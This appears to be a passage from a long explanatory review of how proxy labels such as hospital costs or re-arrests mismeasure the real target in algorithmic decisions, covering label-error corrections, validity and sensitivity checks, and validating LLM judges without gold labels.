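| Max anchor and base rate | 0.20 | 0.54 | 100% | −17% |

Only the −17% would alert the hospital to a mistake. Three of the other four rows have plausible error rates but wrong risks. A hospital that also wants to know the risk with enrolment needs another pair of anchors for the enrolled patients.

### A test with known answers

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with a single feature. The chance of receiving an intervention rose with that feature from 15% to 85%, and the models had to predict what the outcome would be without the intervention. The researchers added label errors only for people who did not receive it. The table shows percent accuracy with 60,000 cases, averaged over ten runs. Each column heading is the value of α₀, and β₀ is always 0.4 minus α₀.

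| Model | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.1 | α₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.3 | α₀ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| True outcomes, but decisions ignored | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Corrected only for treatment | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Both corrections, estimated rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Both corrections, known rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
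| True outcomes without the intervention | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 |

Even with a perfect label correction (second row), accuracy never exceeds 62%. More data would not have helped much, because the models that ignored decisions or label error had stopped improving by 50,000 cases. When the error rates were known, the model with both corrections came within about 5 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on the true outcomes. Leaving out the weights reduced accuracy to between 67% and 69%.

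In the middle column, the model without label correction did better than the one with both corrections. Equal error rates don't move anyone across the 50% threshold, so the surrogate loss couldn't improve the classifications there, and its division by 0.6 added noise. A hospital that needs to know how large a risk is would still have to correct the label.

The treatment-only model did worst when all the errors were of one kind. With α₀ at 0 and β₀ at 0.4, a label rate of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 83%, so the model predicted "no" for many people who were more likely than not to have the outcome. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the model with no correction.

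The results with estimated rates are much weaker. The joint correction was clearly better than the treatment-only model only in the two outer columns. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3 it was slightly worse, though the difference was too small to establish reliably from these runs. The conditions were favourable, since the min and max anchors held exactly. Guerdan and colleagues also chose the training settings by the accuracy of a model with access to the true outcomes, which a hospital could not do. They attribute the loss of accuracy to errors in the estimated rates and weights.

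### Health insurance and job training

The other tests used data on real people from two randomised experiments. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The data covered 12,994 people living alone, with 58 facts about each, and the target was a new diagnosis of a chronic condition within a year. Only about 30% of the winners enrolled, so Guerdan and colleagues treated the offer as the decision. The second experiment offered job training to 297 people and compared them with 425 others, with unemployment as the target.

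Treatment was randomly assigned, so ignorability held in the original data. The researchers then introduced label error and violations of ignorability into the training data, but not the test data. To create label error, they flipped outcomes in the untreated group at chosen rates. To violate ignorability in the Oregon data, they removed lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line, about a tenth of all winners. In the job-training data, they did so by adding 2,490 people from the general population, who were generally better paid and better educated.

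Nobody's outcome is known under both decisions, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy for individuals. Instead, they compared each model's estimate of the average effect with the effect found in the experiment. This was an increase of 1.5 percentage points in diagnoses in Oregon and a fall of 7.7 points in unemployment in the job-training data. A bad model can do well on this measure. Models that ignored decisions estimated effects close to zero, which was near the experimental result in Oregon but far from it in the job-training data.

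The model corrected only for treatment was very sensitive to the flipped labels. The model corrected for both treatment and label error did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes when the error rates were known. When the rates were estimated, it did well with the min anchor and the base rate, but badly with both pairs that included the max anchor.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the true Oregon outcomes. Its lowest predictions were almost zero, so the min anchor was reasonable. Its highest predictions were 0.85 without the offer and 0.81 with it, so nobody was certain to get a diagnosis and the max anchor failed. The max anchor also failed in the job-training data.

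If the min anchor holds and the highest true risk is 0.85, treating that risk as certain divides every estimate by 0.85, so a 60% risk becomes 71%. Comparisons between groups can be distorted more. If the true average risk were 30% in both Oregon groups, dividing by 0.81 in one and 0.85 in the other would produce a false effect of 1.7 points, which is larger than the real one.

The base-rate anchor did well partly because of how the test was scored. The anchor supplies the average risk under each decision, and the test scored models on the difference between those averages, so it did not show how well the method predicts individual risks. Supplying the average wasn't enough on its own, however, since the base-rate anchor did badly when combined with the max anchor. As in the example above, that pair can turn low risks into negative values, which a model that outputs probabilities can't produce.

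Re-weighting made little difference in either experiment. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to learn the right risk for each kind of person without it. In the hospital example, a model that can give severe and mild records separate predictions will learn 60% and 10% from the patients who were not enrolled, with or without weights. A model that had to give everyone the same prediction would learn 17% without weights and the correct average, 30%, with them. The Oregon experiment also had little selection to correct, because the researchers had removed only a tenth of the winners.

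### Error rates that vary with the record

The assumption of fixed error rates is least plausible for the data that motivated the method. The care-management audit found that bills understate need more for Black patients than for White patients. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with separate error rates for each group. With two groups and two decisions, the hospital would need four pairs of error rates and two anchors for each pair. It would have to estimate two of those pairs from the few enrolled patients.

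Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when label noise rates can vary freely from case to case, the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. In the worst case, no method that uses only noisy labels can do much better than ordinary training on them. Doing better requires some correct labels or strong assumptions, and most recent methods use some correct labels.

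In *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes*, Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues (2025) let error rates depend on both the treatment and the record. Their data come from a trial in which children's clinics used either a reminder in the electronic record or the reminder plus practical support to get clinicians to deliver a firearm-safety programme. Clinicians recorded whether they had delivered the programme, but the outcome of interest was whether parents received it. Either strategy could change what clinicians recorded as well as what they did.

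Only a small share of parents answered a survey about this, and those who had received the programme may have been more willing to answer, but the method can still use their answers. Suppose the hospital surveys the families of its 100 severe patients who were not enrolled, and 48 of the 60 families with a crisis reply but only 8 of the other 40. Crises would then make up 86% of the replies, compared with the true 60%. But high costs would still occur in about 70% of the replies with a crisis and 10% of those without one. The hospital can take these error rates from the replies and apply them to the cost labels of all 100 patients.

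This works if, among patients with the same outcome, treatment and record, the label is unrelated to whether the family replies. That is plausible for parents who never see what the clinician recorded, but less plausible for families who have just received a large bill.

*Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (Shen, Isenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same authors, makes more restrictive assumptions. It estimates the effect of high blood pressure on Alzheimer's disease from health records and a smaller set of brain autopsies. It adjusts for who consented to an autopsy, but assumes that error rates are the same whatever the treatment or record. It also assumes ignorability, which health records don't guarantee as a randomised trial would.

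Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, go further by allowing the true outcomes to come from a different population. Their proxies are measurements such as satellite images of burnt fields. One sample contains a randomised treatment and the proxy, while the other links the proxy to the true outcome. Their main assumption is that, given the treatment, outcome and covariates, the proxy has the same distribution in both samples. This is reasonable if the same satellite took the images in both, but less so if the proxy is a hospital bill and the samples come from two hospitals with different prices.

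If the linked sample also records the treatment, the method can allow the treatment to affect the proxy directly. For a yes-or-no proxy, the method is then equivalent to inverting the label rate with separate error rates for each decision, so the linked sample replaces the anchors. The treatment in that sample doesn't have to be assigned at random. If the linked sample doesn't record the treatment, the method has to assume that the treatment affects the proxy only through the outcome. For severe patients in the hospital example, the 4-point difference in label rates would then be divided by 0.6, giving an estimated benefit of about 7 points instead of 40.

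Rambachan and colleagues also show that a common shortcut generally makes a treatment's effect look too small. The shortcut is to train a model to predict the outcome from the proxy, then compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people. Half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 used it. Suppose a programme cuts the crisis rate from 30% to 20% without changing the cost label's error rates, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. The share of patients with high costs falls from 28% to 22%. Among the original 1,000 patients, 75% of those with high costs and 12.5% of those with low costs have a crisis, so the shortcut gives an effect of 0.06 × 62.5 = 3.75 points. Dividing the 6-point fall in high costs by 1 − α − β = 0.6 gives the correct effect of 10 points. In a study of payments to Indian farmers for not burning crops, the researchers estimate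 that the shortcut understated the programme's effect by 47%.

These three methods estimate average effects. They don't train a model to predict each patient's risk under a given decision, although a developer could put their estimated error rates into the re-weighted surrogate loss.

### When the doctors knew more than the record

Guerdan and colleagues consider ignorability the most demanding of their causal assumptions. It is particularly doubtful when past decisions were based on the same kind of judgment that the model is supposed to support. Shen and colleagues make this point about withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest, where doctors act on a prognosis and possibly on unrecorded bedside observations.

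The joint correction doesn't help with this. Suppose doctors again favoured breathless patients, so that only 48 of the 100 severe patients they turned down had a crisis. Of those 100, 38.8% would have high costs, so the correction gives (0.388 − 0.1)/0.6 = 48%. That is the right crisis rate for those patients, but the risk for all severe patients, if none were enrolled, is 60%.

*Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) relaxes ignorability by using an imperfect record of the hidden factor, such as a nurse's tick-box for breathlessness. It assumes that errors in this record are unrelated to treatment, outcomes and other facts, given the factor's true value. This gives bounds on the effect of treatment. The paper also assumes that the outcome is recorded correctly, so a hospital with only cost labels would still have to deal with errors in those labels.

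A hospital can combine the two corrections by assuming a limit on the hidden difference between enrolled and unenrolled patients, then converting the label rates into risks of a crisis. Suppose it assumes that, without the programme, the enrolled severe patients would have been between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to have high costs as those turned down. The share of all severe patients with high costs would then be between 38.8% and 53.4%. If the error rates for unenrolled patients would have applied to everyone, the risk of a crisis is between 48% and 72%. This range includes both the true risk of 60% and the hospital's 50% threshold for enrolment.

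## How can a measurement assumption be tested when the target is never observed?

A hospital that corrects its cost labels has to choose error rates, anchors or limits on hidden differences between patients, and held-out cost labels can't show whether it chose well. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of partial evidence instead, each of which can expose some mistakes but not others.

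### The oracle test

The easiest check, the oracle test, needs no data. Guerdan and colleagues take it from work on child welfare by Chouldechova and others. A team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and lists what would still be wrong. Better prediction can't fix these problems, so most of them concern measurement.

Among the 100 patients who live far from the hospital, even a perfect predictor of cost would miss 32 of the 40 who will have a crisis. Someone who knows that these patients rarely reach the hospital could foresee the problem before anyone trains a model. The test also works for intervention effects, since a perfect predictor of recorded deaths would still give asthmatics with pneumonia a low risk. But the test can reveal only problems that the people using it can think of, and it doesn't show how large those problems are.

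### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts a more systematic set of questions from the social sciences to algorithms. One is whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the following year. Teaching rarely changes that much, so the measure is probably unreliable. Britain's benefits system measured income over a month that began when a person applied, so it could count two monthly payments of £1,000 as a monthly income of £2,000. Repeating the calculation with different starting dates would have exposed the problem.

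A reliability check can't detect an error that repeats. A billing department would get the same total for a patient's care every time, and the total would always omit care the patient needed but never received.

A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to cost as a measure of medical need.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
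|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Mostly, since sick patients tend to cost more |
| Content | Does it cover what matters and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of need? | Probably, if those also depend on access |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Yes, racial differences in access |
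| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Not equally well, since Black patients were sicker at the same predicted cost |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about need? | Not the belief that groups in worse health need more care |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

The convergent question is the easiest to misuse. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Scores from the risk tool COMPAS would probably agree with those from other tools that rely on arrests, because all these tools miss offenders whom police don't catch. The list also sets no threshold for validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree that a team has to argue for. Two teams could therefore answer all seven questions carefully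 and still disagree about whether to use the label.

### Testing on other proxies

A team with several recorded outcomes can train a model on one and test it on the rest. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it at the child-welfare hotline.

The result depends on which other outcomes are available. The cost model gives each distant patient a 14% chance of high cost. If emergency visits miss the same patients as costs do, 14% of the group will have an emergency visit and the model will look well calibrated. A questionnaire that reaches everyone, with an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.3, would be positive for 34% of the group. The gap between 14% and 34% should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that cost is the worse measure, because distant patients might describe their health more pessimistically.

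### Synthetic tests

Researchers can simulate both the true outcomes and the proxy labels, then measure exactly how well a method recovers the true outcomes. This can rule out a method that fails even when its assumptions hold, and show how quickly a method gets less accurate as the data depart from them.

A simulation can't show which simulated world resembles the real one. Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers often design the simulation around the problem their method addresses, which can make them overconfident. In their own work, the max anchor held exactly in the simulation but failed in the Oregon data. A hospital should therefore simulate several error patterns that its doctors find believable, including some that violate the method's assumptions.

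### How much hidden reoffending would overturn a finding?

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies one to the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White ones. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Both sides tested the tool against re-arrests instead of reoffending.

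Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend but escape arrest "hidden recidivists". Their main analysis assumes that police never arrest an innocent person and that they catch every Black reoffender. They describe both assumptions as implausible simplifications and show how to drop them. The second can also mean that the analysis counts only the additional hidden reoffending among White defendants, compared with Black defendants. The data do not show h, the share of White defendants who are hidden recidivists, or the scores these people received.

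Take 100 White defendants. Police re-arrest 40, of whom the tool had rated 20 high-risk. Of the other 60, it had rated 15 high-risk. The tool's false positive rate is 15/60 = 25%, and its false negative rate is 20/40 = 50%. Suppose the rates for Black defendants are 40% and 30%. If 10 of the 60 White defendants without a re-arrest did reoffend, the White rates depend on how the tool had rated those 10:

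| Hidden recidivists rated high-risk | False positive rate, White | Gap from Black rate | False negative rate, White | Gap from Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 25% | 15 points | 50% | 20 points |
| All 10 | 10% | 30 points | 40% | 10 points |
| 4 of 10 | 22% | 18 points | 52% | 22 points |
| None | 30% | 10 points | 60% | 30 points |

Let n be the share of White defendants who were not re-arrested, f the share who were rated high-risk and not re-arrested, and h the share who reoffended but were not re-arrested. The true false positive rate then lies between (f − h)/(n − h) and f/(n − h).

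The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if the tool rated fewer than 25% of the hidden recidivists high-risk, and the gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it rated more than 50% of them high-risk. Both can't be true, so hidden reoffending can't explain both gaps. In the COMPAS data, the two limits are 23% and 52%. If White defendants in fact reoffended as often as Black defendants (h = 12%), most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists would make the disparities larger than they appear.

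The critics' finding about calibration is also fragile. If h were 4%, some distributions of hidden recidivists would make the scores detectably miscalibrated by race, and if h were 7%, all of them would. When Fogliato and colleagues compared the groups at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make the miscalibration detectable if all of them had a score of 8. When the researchers limited the number of hidden recidivists at each level to a tenth of the number of observed White recidivists at that level, it took 30.

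They also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and this one overestimated the re-arrest risk of White offenders. The tool could still be well calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders were hidden recidivists, which would be 6.9% of all White reoffenders.

The Pennsylvania result seems more important than the COMPAS one, because the 20 people in the COMPAS data would all need the same score. A 6.9% gap in detection is easy to believe for some offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to face arrest for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing matters much less. The thresholds also depend on sample size, because a score counts as miscalibrated here only if the miscalibration is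 statistically detectable. With more data, a smaller share of hidden recidivists would be enough to make it detectable.

Without further assumptions, the analysis can be uninformative. The AUC for White defendants is about 0.69 against re-arrest, but with h at 12% it could be from 0.51 to 0.84 against reoffending. Assuming that a White reoffender's chance of arrest doesn't depend on their record would narrow the range. *The Fragility of Fairness* reproduces these bounds with a general computational method that makes the assumptions easy to vary. It also warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously reassuring.

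### Using an unbiased proxy to find a biased one

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses a second proxy to test whether label error differs between groups. It compares people with the same score. A score satisfies "sufficiency" if, among these people, the outcome is equally common in every group.

They call a proxy unbiased if it is unrelated to group membership among people with the same true outcome. Their causal diagrams also assume that the rest of a person's record affects the proxy only through the target. For a yes-or-no proxy, this means its error rates are fixed, so errors can shrink a gap between groups but can't create one.

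A gap in an unbiased proxy therefore shows a gap in the target. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can make a real difference too small to detect. Mhasawade and colleagues say this inference needs further assumptions, related to the idea that causal effects don't happen to cancel out, and they leave the exact conditions to later work.

The logic reverses when the proxy influences the target instead of the other way round, as when high blood pressure stands in for a later stroke. If such a proxy is unbiased, equal proxy rates guarantee equal target rates, but unequal proxy rates don't prove that the target rates differ.

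They applied the approach to the synthetic care-management data, with cost as the biased proxy and chronic conditions as the unbiased one. Among patients given the same score by a cost model that didn't use race, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at cost might try to remove the cost gap by adding race to the model. Adding race made costs about equal at the 55th percentile, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions because the model then predicted lower costs for Black patients and so gave them lower scores.

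The method requires an unbiased proxy, and someone has to justify treating it as unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one. The count of chronic conditions probably misses more illness among Black patients, but that error would hide part of the gap, so the finding still holds. This argument requires knowing the direction of the second proxy's error.

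### Applicants who differ only in age

When the label is a human decision, researchers can measure its bias by experiment. In an audit study, they send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned characteristics, such as age. Older and younger applicants are then equally qualified on average, so researchers can tell that any difference in callbacks is due to age without knowing how good any applicant would have been at the job.

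*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses data from an earlier audit that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might to automate its recruitment.

They also tried to repair the labels. A random forest estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to take callbacks away from some young applicants and give them to some older ones until the two groups had equal callback rates. The table shows the random forest's false positive rate for younger applicants minus its rate for older ones, so a positive number means bias against older applicants.

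| Training data | Test labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deleting rejected older applicants | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deleting rejected older applicants | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

The common fix of equalising callback rates seems to overcorrect and favour older applicants when the model is judged by the original labels, but the same model still favours younger applicants when judged by the repaired labels. For a neural network, the bias on repaired labels was 9.5 points. When Sariola and colleagues doubled the discrimination in the data, the disagreement between the two sets of labels more than doubled.

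The callback gap is strong evidence of biased labels, but the repaired labels are less certain. The experiment shows how many callbacks older applicants lost overall because of their age, not which applicants lost them. The printed algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated advantage from being young, although the paper's reasoning calls for the largest. This may be a misprint. The last row also favours the repair method, because the same procedure produced both the training and the test labels.

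A hospital could run a similar experiment by sending doctors patient files that differ only in the patient's race. This would measure bias in decisions to enrol patients, and it could reveal a prejudice that all the doctors share, for which comparing selection rates gives only weak evidence. It wouldn't measure bias in the cost label, because researchers can't randomly assign patients' lifetime access to care.

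### How people choose a target

Teams often choose a target before they run any of these checks. When a target failed one of their five criteria, the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed might replace it or combine several outcomes into one. They then reassessed the result and tried again, and sometimes gave up on the project. This process favors predictability over validity because predictability is expressed as a number.

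*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested whether fast software makes this worse. The 48 participants, recruited from science and engineering courses, had to choose a target that showed whether the pandemic had harmed students' mental health or academic performance. They could use any of ten survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates. The software trained a model for each choice and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model found.

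Each participant used two of four interfaces. One made no recommendations, and the others ranked candidates by relevance to the goal, by sensitivity, or by both. When participants had no recommendations or a ranking by sensitivity, they chose targets that the models predicted better but that were less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. Without recommendations, they tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones with higher sensitivity. They don't seem to have noticed, since participants rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever interface they used.

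A language model scored relevance by comparing the wording of each target with the goal. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the participants' own relevance judgments, so it wasn't only an artefact of the model's score. Experts might be harder to sway than students. Sensitivity is also easy to raise, since a model that predicts "yes" for everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

Showing a relevance score is an easy way to slow the drift, but the score reflects only face validity. "Cost of care" would probably score well as a measure of "need for care" because the phrases are similar.

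### When there may be no single true label

All these checks assume that the target has a true value, even if nobody can see it. This is reasonable for reoffending but less so for the toxicity of a comment. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study the problem for language models used to judge the output of other AI systems. Developers usually validate such a judge by asking several people to rate each item, combining their answers into a "gold label", and measuring how often the judge agrees with it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions to these judges.

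Suppose ten people must label each of two comments "toxic" or "not toxic". All ten find both labels reasonable for the first comment, and three happen to choose "toxic". For the second, three are sure it is toxic and seven are sure it isn't. The recorded votes are identical, but if the raters could tick every label they considered reasonable, all ten would tick "toxic" for the first comment and only three would for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from forced choices, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options include something like "maybe" for people who accept both labels.

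They tested five language models on a public set of comments whose raters had faced such a forced choice. The unknown quantity, r, is the chance that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows, for two of the models, how often the model and the human ratings led to the same decision about whether to allow a comment.

| r | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
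|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 agrees most with the majority vote in every row, but if r is 0.3, it is 34% worse than the best available judge. Mistral Small's improvement as r rises doesn't necessarily make it a good judge, since a model that called every comment toxic would also improve. The models are old, but newer ones wouldn't help a developer work out r from the recorded votes.

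Asking raters better questions would help. In simulations, collecting one rating per item with a "maybe" option worked as well as collecting three ratings per item without it. A hospital that asks doctors to judge medical need could let them mark cases where either answer is reasonable. It could then distinguish patients doctors disagree about from patients each doctor considers borderline.
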